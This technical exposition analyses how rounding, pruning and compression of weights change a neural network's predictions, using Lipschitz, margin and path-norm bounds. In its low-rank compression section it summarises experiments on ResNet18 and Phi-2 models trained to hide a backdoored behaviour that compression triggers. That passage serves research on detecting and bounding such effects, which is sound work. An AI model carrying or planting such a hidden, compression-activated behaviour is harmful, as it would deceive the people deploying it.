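A bound made of spectral norms shows damping only when some of the norms are below 1. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Perturbed Forward-Backward Passes* (2026) analyzes how errors accumulate when no layer's Jacobian stretches a vector by more than a factor of C. Over N layers, the worst-case factor is max{1, C^N}, so it grows with depth only if C exceeds 1. If C is 0.9, an error that passes through 50 layers shrinks to at most about 0.5% of its original length.

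Making every weight smaller doesn't necessarily make a network more robust, though, because the output shrinks along with the change in it. In the 50-layer chain, setting every weight to 0.9 reduces the output to about 0.005, but raising every weight by 1% still raises that output by 64%.

Later layers reduce the relative error when they shrink the error more than the signal. Suppose each of ten layers keeps the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, so each layer has spectral norm 1. If the input is (1, 0) and a change in the first layer adds 0.01 to the second coordinate, the nine later layers reduce this error to about 0.00002 and leave the signal unchanged. The norm bound on the error is still 0.01 because it doesn't depend on the error's direction.

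ReLU removes an error completely when it falls on a neuron that stays off, as in the toy network. The last layer can also discard much of the error that reaches it. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* that most networks have far fewer outputs than hidden units, so a weight change can affect the output only through a small set of directions. For example, a last layer with 4,096 inputs and 10 outputs responds to at most 10 independent directions, and an error pointing in a random direction has only about 5% of its length along those directions.

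Residual networks, in which skip connections add each layer's input to its result, are a less clear case. Yi and colleagues' bound for these networks replaces each ‖Wᵢ‖ with ‖Wᵢ‖ + 1, and the product of these factors still grows exponentially with depth if the norms stay fixed. For ten layers with norm 1, the product is 1,024, compared with 1 without skip connections. The bound therefore doesn't support their argument that skip connections prevent exponential amplification because errors travel additively along them.

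Errors no longer grow exponentially with depth if each layer's contribution shrinks as the network gets deeper. *The Price of Locality* (2026) studies networks with L layers that multiply each layer's contribution by 1/L before adding it to the layer's input. If the unscaled contribution never stretches an error by more than a factor of ρ, each layer multiplies the inherited error by at most 1 + ρ/L, and all L layers together multiply it by at most e^ρ. The e in the perturbation lemma comes from the same limit. The new error in each layer is also smaller by a factor of L.

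### No constant holds for all weights

A network with more than one layer has no finite L_θ that works for all weights, because its output contains products of weights, as in the first section's example of two single-weight layers. This is still true with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged, and with more layers, since the added weights can all be 1.

Any value of L_θ therefore has to come with a bounded region of weights. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2022), in *Approximation speed of quantized vs. unquantized ReLU neural networks and beyond*, worked out how the constant depends on the size of that region. They allow all ReLU networks of a given shape whose weight matrices and bias vectors have norm at most r, where r is at least 1, and measure a weight change by its largest single entry. For d layers, the constant is at least

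c′ · d · r^(d−1)

and at most

c · (width) · d² · r^(d−1)

where c and c′ don't depend on the depth. With one layer, r drops out. With two or more, both expressions grow without limit as r does. The lower one comes from explicit weight settings, so exponential growth with depth is unavoidable for the worst network in the region if r is above 1. Gonon and colleagues leave open whether the extra factor of width times depth in the upper one is necessary.

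Their result implies that, to keep the worst-case rounding error fixed as the network gets deeper, the grid spacing has to shrink at least as fast as r^(d−1) grows. If r is 2, each additional layer requires at least one more bit per weight. A particular trained network may need far fewer bits, because this guarantee has to cover every network in the region.

The condition in the perturbation lemma also defines a bounded region, centred on the trained weights. Inside it, every layer's norm is at most 1 + 1/d times its original value, and the Jacobian gives a local constant for the two-step argument:

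**L_θ ≤ e · M · √(1/‖W₁‖² + … + 1/‖W_d‖²)**

For ten layers with norm 1 and inputs of length at most 1, this is about 8.6. With norm 2, it is about 4,400.

### Limits on individual weights

Spectral norms don't suit rounding very well, since rounding limits how far each weight moves rather than how much the whole change can stretch a vector. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound for the case where each weight's change is limited. The bound applies directly to the gap between two classes' logits, which determines whether a prediction changes.

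Suppose every weight in layer k moves by at most ε, and write ‖v‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Each neuron in layer k then receives an error of at most ε · ‖hₖ₋₁‖₁. A neuron in the next layer adds up these errors, multiplied by its weights, so its own error is at most Rₖ₊₁ times as large, where R is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the matrix. This continues up to the last layer, where the gap between classes i and j depends on the difference between their rows of weights, wᵢ and wⱼ. The gap changes by at most

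**ε · ‖hₖ₋₁‖₁ · Rₖ₊₁ · … · R_(d−1) · ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₁**

If the last layer itself changes, the limit is 2ε · ‖h_(d−1)‖₁, because one class's weights can all fall while the other's all rise.

When several layers change, Tsai and colleagues add up the terms for each layer. They avoid a separate interaction term by using perturbed activations instead of the original ones. Because activations after ReLU are never negative, the perturbed activations are largest when every weight increases by the maximum allowed amount, except in the first layer, where a weight must increase if its input is positive and decrease if its input is negative. The paper's shorthand for the combined bound uses column sums, but its proof supports row sums.

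In the toy network, the last-layer limit is exact for the perturbation from the first section, which moved two last-layer weights by 0.25 with incoming activations (4, 0). The limit is 2 × 0.25 × 4 = 2, and the margin fell by 2, from 4 to 2. If each first-layer weight changes by up to 0.1, the limit is 0.4, but the margin can fall by at most 0.2 because the second hidden unit stays off.

Tsai and colleagues also describe when a three-layer network reaches the bound after a change to its first layer. The final weights should be positive, with each of one class's weights larger than the corresponding weight for the other class, and all rows of the middle matrix should have the same absolute sum. The neurons have to stay active, and the errors reaching them must not cancel.

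Row sums are a disadvantage in wide networks. If a square layer has 1,024 neurons and random weights with variance 1/1,024, its spectral norm is about 2, but its largest row sum is about 27. The elementwise bound starts from a better description of rounding but loses that advantage as the error passes through more layers.

### The first-order approximation

For very small weight changes, the interactions are negligible and the errors from different layers simply add up. Write uₗ for the change to layer l as a single vector of weights and Jₗ for the Jacobian of the logits with respect to that layer's weights. Yi and colleagues use the approximation

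**f(x; θ + δ) − f(x; θ) ≈ J₁u₁ + J₂u₂ + … + J_d u_d**

Each term is the error from one changed layer, carried through the original weights of the later layers. Unlike the norm bounds, the sum uses the real activations and accounts for which neurons are on, and errors from different layers can cancel. It can also identify weight changes that have no first-order effect on the output. If a layer has a million weights and the network has 10 outputs, at most 10 independent directions in that layer's weights affect the output to first order for a given input. These directions generally differ between inputs, so many more can matter across a dataset.

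Yi and colleagues bound the size of each Jacobian by B times the product of the other layers' spectral norms. Multiplying each bound by the size of that layer's weight change and summing over the layers gives M times the sum of the relative changes. This is the perturbation lemma without its factor of e, which therefore accounts for changes of finite size.

Yi and colleagues get a bound from the approximation by dropping the remainder and using the fact that the squared length of the sum is at most d times the sum of the terms' squared lengths. This bound can fail for finite changes. In the 50-layer chain with weights of 1, the bound on the output change is 0.5 when each weight rises by 1%, but the output actually rises by 0.64. When each weight rises by 0.1%, the first-order estimate of 0.050 is close to the true change of 0.051. At 10%, the estimate is 5, while the output rises by about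 116.

The approximation also misses neurons that switch on. In the toy network at x = (1, 1), the second hidden unit is off, so the Jacobian for its incoming weights is zero and the approximation predicts that changing them by any amount has no effect. But adding 4 to the lower-left entry of W₁ raises that unit's pre-activation from −3 to 1 and changes the logits from (4, 0, 0) to (4, 1, 1).

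## From the bound to a safe size of weight change

L_θ limits how far a weight change of a given size can move the logits. Whether the prediction changes also depends on the margin, which determines how far the logits must move before another class overtakes the predicted one.

### The margin threshold

Suppose a weight change makes class w overtake the predicted class t. The gap between their logits was at least the margin, so the fall in t's logit and the rise in w's must add up to at least the margin. In Euclidean distance, the shortest way to close the gap is to share it equally, with t falling by half the margin and w rising by half. Even then the logits move by margin/√2. They can't move by more than L_θ · ‖δ‖, so a prediction can flip only if

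**margin ≤ √2 · L_θ · ‖δ‖**

Evans and Tanner prove this by adapting an earlier result about input changes. Their result shows that no weight change δ shorter than margin/(√2 · L_θ) can flip the prediction.

In the toy network, the margin is 4 and L_θ is 4 when only the last layer changes, so the safe size is about 0.707. Doubling the perturbation from the first section moves two weights by 0.5 each. This change also has length 0.707 and produces a tie, so the threshold is exact. The threshold is also exact for any network when only the last layer changes, because L_θ is then the length of the incoming activation and no later layer can damp the change.

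Evans and Tanner also state the threshold for other norms. For rounding, a natural choice is to measure δ by the largest change in any single weight, and the change in output by the largest change in any single logit. The factor √2 then becomes 2, and L_θ must be defined with the same two norms.

The argument also works when the model's answer is wrong, if we replace the margin with the gap between the model's first and second choices. It then guarantees only that the answer stays the same.

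Both the margin and L_θ depend on the input, so every input has its own safe size. A guarantee for a whole dataset has to use the smallest safe size, and a single input whose top two scores are nearly tied can bring that close to zero. Similarly, if a language model always picks the highest-scoring token, a 1,000-token answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if the weight change is below the safe size at all 1,000 steps.

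### Why the loss is a poor substitute

The margin is the logarithm of the correct class's probability divided by its strongest rival's. Cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's probability, so two inputs with the same loss can have very different margins. For example, if the correct class has probability 0.4 and its two rivals have 0.39 and 0.21, the margin is only 0.025. If it instead has a hundred rivals with probability 0.006 each, the margin is 4.2. The loss is 0.92 in both cases, but for equal L_θ the second prediction can withstand a weight change about 166 times as large.

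Certifying a prediction through the loss gives a weaker guarantee than using the margin. A loss below ln 2 means the prediction is correct. The toy network's loss starts at 0.036, so its prediction stays correct as long as the loss rises by less than 0.657. Since √2 · L_θ is 5.66, this allows a weight change of 0.116, about a sixth of what the margin allows. When the loss already exceeds ln 2, as in the example with a hundred rivals, this method guarantees nothing.

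### The smallest change to one layer

Weight changes below the threshold are too small to flip a prediction, but a larger change may also be harmless. Evans and Tanner therefore also solve for the smallest change to one layer's weights that produces a desired new output.

Let h be the activation arriving at the layer, and let v be the change in the layer's own output, before ReLU, that would make the later layers produce the desired logits. The weight change ΔW has to satisfy ΔW · h = v. For one input, the smallest solution is

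**ΔW = v hᵀ / ‖h‖², with ‖ΔW‖_F = ‖v‖ / ‖h‖**

Each entry of ΔW is one entry of v times one entry of h, divided by ‖h‖². Any other solution is this ΔW plus a nonzero matrix Q with Qh = 0. The rows of Q are perpendicular to h and therefore to the rows of ΔW, which are multiples of h. The squared norms of ΔW and Q therefore add, so including Q makes the change larger.

In the toy network's last layer, h is (4, 0). The nearest tie is at logits (2, 2, 0), so v is (−2, 2, 0). The formula lowers the top-left weight by 0.5 and raises the weight below it by 0.5, which is the same doubled perturbation as before.

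For several inputs, the activations become the columns of a matrix H and the required changes become the columns of V. The formula is then

**ΔW = V · H⁺**

where H⁺ is the *pseudoinverse* of H, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. It makes the change large when inputs that need different treatment produce similar activations. For example, suppose a layer with one output receives (1, 0) for one input and (1, 0.1) for another, and we want to raise the output by 1 on the second. If the first input doesn't matter, a weight change of length 0.995 is enough. If its output has to stay the same, the change must be (0, 10), which is about ten times as long.

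If two inputs produce identical activations but need different changes, no exact solution exists, and the formula returns the least-squares compromise.

### Running the later layers backward

To find v, we have to work backward from the desired logits to a layer output that would produce them. Evans and Tanner assume that the later layers are *locally invertible*, meaning that this backward step is well defined near the current values.

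The toy network's first layer violates the assumption in two ways. Its second hidden unit outputs zero, which doesn't determine the input to the ReLU. The last two rows of W₂ are also equal, so the second and third logits are always equal, and no change to the first layer can produce the logits (2, 2, 0).

ReLU causes no trouble if every unit is on both before and after the change, because it then acts as the identity. Invertibility still fails in a strict sense if the layer is wider than the output, because many layer outputs then lead to the same logits. Evans and Tanner point out that the formula needs only one such output to exist nearby. However, the resulting weight change is the smallest possible only if v leads to the nearest one.

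The formula is also less exact for networks with pooling layers, which replace a patch of values with their maximum or average. Evans and Tanner fill the patch with the pooled value when working backward, and note that this typically gives an upper bound on the smallest change that produces the new output. A change of that size can produce the output, but a smaller one might too, so the bound doesn't show that smaller changes are safe.

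Rounding raises a further problem because it changes every layer. The smallest total change across several layers can't be larger than the single-layer minimum, since the other layers can be left unchanged, but it may be smaller. Evans and Tanner find no closed formula for it. The Lipschitz threshold covers changes to several layers, as do the elementwise bounds of Tsai and colleagues. Evans and Tanner call those bounds far less precise than their own formula because they are based on the worst case in each layer, but using the worst case also makes them hold for every change within the limit.

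### Tests on small networks

Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer classifier with two-dimensional inputs and four classes. The classifier used *leaky ReLU*, which is invertible because it multiplies negative numbers by a small positive slope instead of replacing them with zero. The theoretical minimum weight change ranged from 0.421 down to 0.104. The prediction flipped in all seven runs where the weight change exceeded the minimum and in none of the other eight. The theorem implies only that smaller changes fail to reach the chosen output, since a larger change can leave the prediction unchanged if it points in another direction.

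In Evans and Tanner's ten-layer linear network, the Lipschitz threshold rose and fell with the measured changes while staying below them. Those changes were largest in the first layer, dropped sharply in the second, grew gradually with depth and fell again in the last. Evans and Tanner attribute the pattern at the two ends to the different dimensions of the first and last layers, and the growth in between partly to the desired output change lining up with directions that the network transmits weakly.

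In the worst case, the threshold shrinks exponentially with depth, but here it was much closer to the exact single-layer change than that would suggest. This is probably because Evans and Tanner estimated L_θ from the network itself instead of using a product of layer norms, which corresponds to the worst alignment at every layer.

### Low-rank compression

When low-rank compression affects only the last layer, we can calculate exactly how much the margin between the top two classes changes. Each discarded singular direction reduces the margin by the product of its singular value, how strongly the input activates it, and how strongly it favours the predicted class over the runner-up. If the input doesn't activate a direction, or the direction affects both classes equally, discarding it leaves the margin unchanged.

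Evans and Tanner applied this to ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, after training it to hide a behaviour that compression activates. Discarding one of the last layer's ten singular directions reduced a normal image's margin from 19.24 to 14.90. An image containing the behaviour's trigger started with a margin of 8.21 and lost 16.74, so its prediction flipped. The weight change was the same for both images, so its norm alone wasn't enough to tell which prediction would flip.

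Evans and Tanner also compared the two methods on Phi-2, a language model with 32 blocks, by compressing one matrix in every block. These matrices have rank at most 2,560. On the validation examples they considered, the Lipschitz threshold predicted no change in output down to about rank 2,100, which discards 18% of the directions. Their single-layer formula, with the later layers replaced by a linear approximation, predicted no change down to about rank 1,900, which discards 26%. The linear approximation also indicated that later blocks were more sensitive than earlier ones. Evans and Tanner describe this approximation as a tool for sensitivity analysis rather than a formal certificate.

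Another of their experiments shows that such figures don't carry over from one model to another. They compressed the same set of matrices to rank 2,000, between the two predictions. An ordinary backdoored version of Phi-2, which responded to its trigger with or without compression, kept its 91% accuracy on normal questions, but the accuracy of a version whose hidden behaviour depended on compression fell from 87.5% to 55%.

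### Pruning a ResNet18

The most detailed test of the threshold follows a single image through a ResNet18 as Evans and Tanner prune more and more of the network's weights. The image's margin was 2.55 before pruning, and their estimate of L_θ was about 564. The safe size is therefore

2.55 / (√2 × 564) ≈ 0.0032

| Weights pruned | Size of weight change | Largest margin change allowed | Margin after pruning |
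|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 11% | 0.0068 (corrected) | 5.40 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

The paper gives 0.0168 as the size of the change at 11%, which must be an error. That size would give a bound of 13.4, not the printed 5.40, and would make pruning 11% of the weights a larger change than pruning 12%. Dividing 5.40 by √2 · L_θ gives 0.0068. Both bounds exceed the margin, so the conclusion is the same with either number.

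So the threshold rules out a flip at 10% sparsity but not at 11%, and the prediction flips at 17%. The bound is looser than these percentages suggest, because the first 10% of weights removed are so close to zero that the network barely changes. Going from 10% to 17% sparsity makes the weight change 46 times as large. The prediction flips when the norm of the weight change is between 0.073 and 0.091, which is 23 to 29 times the safe size.

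Much of this gap comes from the direction of the weight change. The estimate of 564 applies to the direction in weight space to which the logits are most sensitive, but pruning moved the weights in a much less sensitive direction. At 16% sparsity, the margin fell by 1.32, while the bound allowed a fall of 57.77. At 17%, it fell by 5.38, about a fourteenth of what the bound allowed.

If a pruned model already exists, running it on the image is a simpler test. The threshold is more useful when the weight change isn't known in advance, as with a future hardware fault, because it covers every change up to the safe size.

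### Is the threshold provable?

Evans and Tanner describe their compression thresholds as provable. The inequality is a theorem, but it requires an upper bound on L_θ, and the value of 564 is an estimate that may be below L_θ but cannot be above it.

They obtained it by *power iteration*, which starts with a random direction in weight space and measures how the logits respond to a small step forward and backward along it. Backpropagation then finds the weight direction that contributes most to that response, and the next round starts from there. After about ten rounds, the direction settles near the most sensitive one, and the procedure returns the size of the response per unit of weight change. Stopping early gives a value that is too low, because no direction produces a larger response than the most sensitive one. The error is probably small here, since repeated runs differed by only about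 0.2%.

A bigger problem is that the procedure examines the network only at its original weights. The Lipschitz constant depends on the largest Jacobian norm anywhere in the region, so the Jacobian at one point gives only a lower bound on the constant. Using too low a constant makes the safe size too large. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) extends the rule about the largest norm to functions with corners, such as ReLU networks.

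A safe size estimated from the Jacobian at the current weights can be far too large. Suppose the first logit is fixed at 1 and the second is 100 · ReLU(w), where w is a weight equal to −0.01. The ReLU is inactive, so the Jacobian with respect to w is zero and the estimated safe size is infinite. But raising w by 0.02 produces a tie, and any larger increase flips the prediction. The true Lipschitz constant is 100, which gives a safe size of 0.007.

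The ten-layer linear test couldn't have revealed this problem. When only one layer of a linear network changes, the output is a linear function of that layer's weights, so the Jacobian is the same everywhere.

For the ResNet18 pruned to 10% sparsity, the bound was 1.61 and the margin was 2.55, so the prediction is still safe if the true constant is up to 58% higher than the estimate. The true constant seems likely to stay within that limit over such a short distance, but this is a judgement about how smoothly the network behaves, and Evans and Tanner don't prove it.

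Sampling more points doesn't turn an estimate into a proof either. Luo and colleagues describe a method called CLEVER, which measures gradients at random points around an input and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the largest. Goodfellow (2018) objects in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each input to one of 255 levels per unit before passing it to an ordinary network. The output is then flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are all zero and CLEVER rates the network as perfectly robust, even though the network is still sensitive to changes that cross a step. A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, but replacing the jumps with very narrow ramps gives it one, and random samples will still almost always miss the ramps.

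The same thing can happen with weights. If a network rounds its stored weights before using them, its output is a staircase function of those weights, with zero gradient almost everywhere.

### What a certificate needs

A certificate needs an upper bound on L_θ that holds for every weight setting the change could reach. For one known weight change, the bound only has to hold along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. For every change up to size r, it has to hold throughout the ball of radius r around the old weights, and a larger ball can have a larger constant.

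Suppose a network's first logit is w₁ · w₂ and its second is always 0. Both weights are 2, so the margin is 4. The Jacobian norm at this point is √8 ≈ 2.83, which suggests a safe size of 1. But within distance r of these weights, the Jacobian norm can be as high as 2.83 + r. The certificate therefore requires √2 · (2.83 + r) · r < 4, which holds only for r below 0.78. The nearest tie is at distance 2, where one of the weights reaches zero, so the suggested safe size of 1 is correct, although the calculation at one point doesn't prove it.

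The product of layer norms from the previous section gives a valid upper bound on L_θ, but it can be extremely loose. For the random ten-layer network described there, the bound is about 100,000. A prediction with a margin of 1 would then be certified only against weight changes smaller than about 0.000007.

Bounds for a specific network can do better. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives one for a family of networks with a single hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, and weights between −2 and 2. Changing one hidden weight by e moves its unit by at most e, because no input exceeds 1. The unit's outgoing weight is at most 2 in size, so the output moves by at most 2e. Adding up such terms for all the weights limits the output change for every allowed input at once, whichever units switch on or off. The bound needs the fixed range of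 weights, because the factor of 2 wouldn't hold without it.

Evans and Tanner also cite Weng and colleagues (2020), who compute regions of weight space in which a prediction is guaranteed not to change.

### Why exact constants are hard to compute

An exact Lipschitz constant would give the best threshold of this form, but computing it can be impractical. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. The Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm among the patterns that occur. Virmaux and Scaman (2018) prove in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the input Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP.

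Lipschitz results for inputs also help bound the effect of weight changes. If only one layer changes, the later layers receive a shifted input, so L_θ for that layer is the length of the activation entering it times the Lipschitz constant of the later layers with respect to their own input.

Approximating the constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. For networks with three layers, the 2025 paper *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* explains that an earlier result makes it NP-hard to approximate the constant within any factor. The difficulty is in telling whether the constant is zero. Any such approximation would have to do this, because it must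 be zero exactly when the true constant is.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, asks whether some fault in a network's weights can lead to an unsafe output. With fixed weights and no nonlinear functions, a network is a linear function of its input, and the usual verification questions are easy. If the weights can vary, the output contains products of unknowns, such as w₁ · w₂. Wurm proves that the problem is then as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. This remains true even when each weight can vary only within a very small range.

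Soltanalian shows that the hard cases do not depend on finely tuned weights, at least for checking whether a ReLU network's output stays below a limit for all inputs. Under another standard assumption, no exact method can be fast on average for every starting network, even after adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. This result is about the worst starting networks, so trained networks may well be easier.

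Despite these results, an algorithm can still find a useful upper bound for a particular network. Jordan and Dimakis turn the search over on-off patterns into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. This takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping early still gives a valid upper bound. They consider the method unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, describe faster methods that bound the Jacobian layer by layer, and report that one of them comes close to the exact method's precision on somewhat larger models. These methods all vary the input and keep the weights fixed. They could be adapted to a change in one layer's weights, but rounding changes every layer, which reintroduces the products of unknown weights.

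## When layer norms misstate how sensitive the network is

Most practical upper bounds on L_θ start from the norms of the weight matrices. In a ReLU network, those norms can change enormously while the function stays the same. In a network with batch normalization, every matrix can have spectral norm 1 or less while the output is exponentially sensitive to the weights. Self-attention, which language models rely on, has no Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded, no matter how small its weights are.

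### One function, many sets of weights

Suppose a network has one hidden neuron and outputs v · max(0, ux). The weights (u, v) = (1, 1) and (u, v) = (100, 0.01) both give the function max(0, x), because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z) for any c > 0. Every hidden neuron in a ReLU network has this *rescaling symmetry*. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number never changes the network's output.

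As a result, the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of the distance between their functions. The two settings above are about 99 apart but give the same output for every input. Any bound of the form "constant times ‖δ‖" still allows their outputs to differ, and rescaling by 10,000 instead of 100 makes the allowed difference about a hundred times larger. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) point out in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* that such a bound can be arbitrarily pessimistic, because rescaling can increase the weight distance indefinitely without affecting the change in output.

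Rescaling does change the effect of a fixed-size weight change. At x = 1, adding 0.01 to v raises the output by 0.01 in the first version and by 1 in the second. Rounding both weights to the nearest 0.1 leaves (1, 1) unchanged but turns (100, 0.01) into (100, 0), so the network outputs zero for every input. The norm of the Jacobian with respect to the weights rises from 1.41 to 100. This increase reflects a real change in sensitivity, because the output is now a hundred times more sensitive to v, though a hundred times less sensitive to u.

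Scaling each layer's rounding grid to its largest weight removes part of the problem, because multiplying the whole layer by 100 then multiplies the rounding errors by 100 too. But this doesn't help if different neurons in the layer are scaled by different factors.

Rescaling neurons by different factors can also inflate the product of layer norms. For example, a network with two hidden neurons computes max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) when W₁ is the identity matrix and W₂ = (1, 1). The product of the spectral norms is √2, which is also the function's input Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 raises the product to about 100 but leaves the function and its Lipschitz constant unchanged.

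### Measuring paths instead of weights

The product u · v is 1 in both versions of the one-neuron network. Gonon and colleagues build their bound from products of this kind. A *path* runs from an input through the network to an output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. Biases add paths that start at hidden neurons. Write Φ(θ) for the list of all these products and ‖x‖_∞ for the largest absolute entry of the input. As before, ‖·‖₁ is a sum of absolute values. If no weight changes sign,

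**‖f(x; θ′) − f(x; θ)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖_∞, 1) · ‖Φ(θ′) − Φ(θ)‖₁**

Rescaling a neuron leaves both sides of the inequality unchanged. The inequality holds because a ReLU network's output is a sum over its active paths, and each path contributes the product of its weights times the input where it starts. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output can't change by more than the largest input times the total change in these products.

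To deal with switching, the proof moves the weights gradually from their old values to their new ones, each at a constant percentage rate. The neurons switch only finitely many times along the way, so the proof can apply the simple estimate between switches and add up the results. Because the rates are constant, each path's product moves in only one direction, so the sizes of its changes between switches add up to exactly the size of its total change.

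The sign condition is necessary. Changing (u, v) from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) leaves the only path product at 1, so the right side is zero. But the function changes from max(0, x) to −max(0, −x), and at x = 1 the output falls from 1 to 0.

Pruning always meets the condition, because it replaces weights with zero, which has no sign. It also makes the bound easy to compute, even though a large network has far too many paths to list. Pruning can only shrink each path's product of weights toward zero, so ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁ equals ‖Φ(θ)‖₁ − ‖Φ(θ′)‖₁. Each of these *path norms* can be computed in one forward pass, with all weights replaced by their absolute values and an input of all ones. Max-pooling layers need a small adjustment.

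In the toy classifier from the first section, the nonzero path products are 4, −3 and −3, so the path norm is 10. Pruning the weight −3 in the first layer reduces the path norm to 4, and the bound on the output change is 6 for any input with entries between −1 and 1. The logits go from (4, 3, 3) to (4, 0, 0) at x = (1, −1), a total change of exactly 6, and don't change at x = (1, 1).

Rounding to the nearest point on a grid that is symmetric about zero also preserves signs, so the inequality still applies. But some weights grow and others shrink, so the shortcut of subtracting one path norm from the other can underestimate the true path distance. Gonon and colleagues use the shortcut only for rounding that always goes toward zero or always away from it. Ordinary rounding can be handled by adding an intermediate network that takes the smaller absolute value of each weight before and after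 rounding. Weights only shrink from the original network to the intermediate one, and only grow from there to the rounded one, so the shortcut works for both steps, and adding the two results gives a valid bound.

The path bound is invariant under rescaling but can still be loose, because taking absolute values removes all cancellation between paths, and wide networks have a lot of it. With ten square layers of width 1,024 and the random weights described earlier, the path norm is about 4 × 10¹⁵ for each output. If every weight shrinks by 1%, the path bound allows each output to change by up to 4 × 10¹⁴. For the same inputs, the product of spectral norms limits the entire output to about a million. The path bound is tighter than the group's earlier bound for plain layered networks, which depends on the largest change in any single weight. The improvement is at least a factor of the depth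 whenever some input entry has an absolute value of 1 or more.

### A pruning test

Gonon and colleagues also use the bound to choose which weights to prune. They score each weight by summing the absolute values of all the path products that include it. Removing a set of weights changes a single output by at most the sum of their scores times max(‖x‖_∞, 1). Both weights of the one-neuron network score 1 in either version, whereas magnitude pruning would treat the weight of 0.01 as negligible.

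They tested the rule on a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. In some runs they first rescaled the trained network's channels by random factors of 1, 128 or 4,096 without changing its function. They then pruned the network, reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained it. The unpruned network's accuracy was 67.7%.

| Weights pruned | Path score, with or without rescaling | Magnitude | Magnitude after rescaling |
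|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| 40% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 15.8% |

Rescaling the weights without changing the function ruined magnitude pruning at high pruning levels, while the path scores selected the same weights as before. Before the rescaling, magnitude pruning did slightly better than the path scores at every level. The large scaling factors were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces scales uneven enough to cause this problem. Because the pruned networks were retrained, their accuracy doesn't test how well the bound predicts the immediate change in output.

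The networks in this theory can contain pooling, skip connections and batch normalization, but not attention, so the result doesn't cover transformers.

### Batch normalization can hide exponential sensitivity

During training, batch normalization rescales each neuron's values using statistics from the whole batch of examples. Soleymani and colleagues study a simplified form in which a batch of activations is a matrix with one row per example and one column per neuron, and normalization divides each column by its length.

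Because normalization divides out the scale of a layer's weights, multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the output. Halving the weights leaves the function the same but doubles its sensitivity to a weight change of fixed size. Shrinking the weights therefore makes the network more sensitive, even though it reduces the product of layer norms.

The theorem that Soleymani and colleagues prove doesn't depend on tiny weights. For every depth m of at least 2, they show that some network has spectral norm at most 1 in every layer and yet, for a fixed input batch,

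**L_θ ≥ c · e^(γm)**

where c and γ are positive numbers that don't depend on the depth. The network needs no ReLU or other nonlinear activation, so the growth comes entirely from the weights and the normalization.

This can happen even in a network with two neurons per layer. Suppose the two columns of activations, a and b, have length 1 and point in almost the same direction. Let the next weight matrix be a rotation by 30°, which replaces them with 0.87a + 0.5b and 0.87b − 0.5a. A rotation has spectral norm 1 and preserves distances. But since a and b are nearly equal, the first new column has length about 1.37 and the second only about 0.37. Normalization divides each column by its length, which stretches the second by a factor of 2.7. Together, the rotation and normalization double the angle between the columns.

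Ten such layers increase an angle of 0.00001 to about 0.01. If the two columns had been identical at the start, they would have stayed identical. So two almost identical batches end up about a thousand times further apart. At this rate, fifty layers could amplify a small enough difference by 10¹⁵, even though the product of the layers' spectral norms remains 1.

For a rotation by an angle φ below 45°, each layer multiplies the angle between the columns by 1/cos 2φ. This factor grows without limit as φ approaches 45°, because the second column almost vanishes before the division. Practical implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which limits how far one layer can stretch a column. At 30° the constant has almost no effect, so it doesn't prevent the growth over many layers.

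The general proof extends this idea to wider networks. A matrix is *rank-deficient* if one of its columns is a combination of the others, as when two are identical. Soleymani and colleagues give each normalized activation matrix a score between 0, for a rank-deficient matrix, and 1, for one whose columns are all perpendicular. An earlier theorem shows that a random rotation followed by normalization raises a low score by at least a fixed percentage on average, so some rotation must raise it by at least that much. Using such a rotation in every layer brings the score close to 1 after m layers, even if it was exponentially small initially.

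A matrix with an exponentially small score is exponentially close to a rank-deficient matrix. Rotating and rescaling columns never increases a matrix's rank, so the second matrix stays rank-deficient through every layer. After m layers, the first matrix has nearly perpendicular columns, so the two are at least a fixed distance apart.

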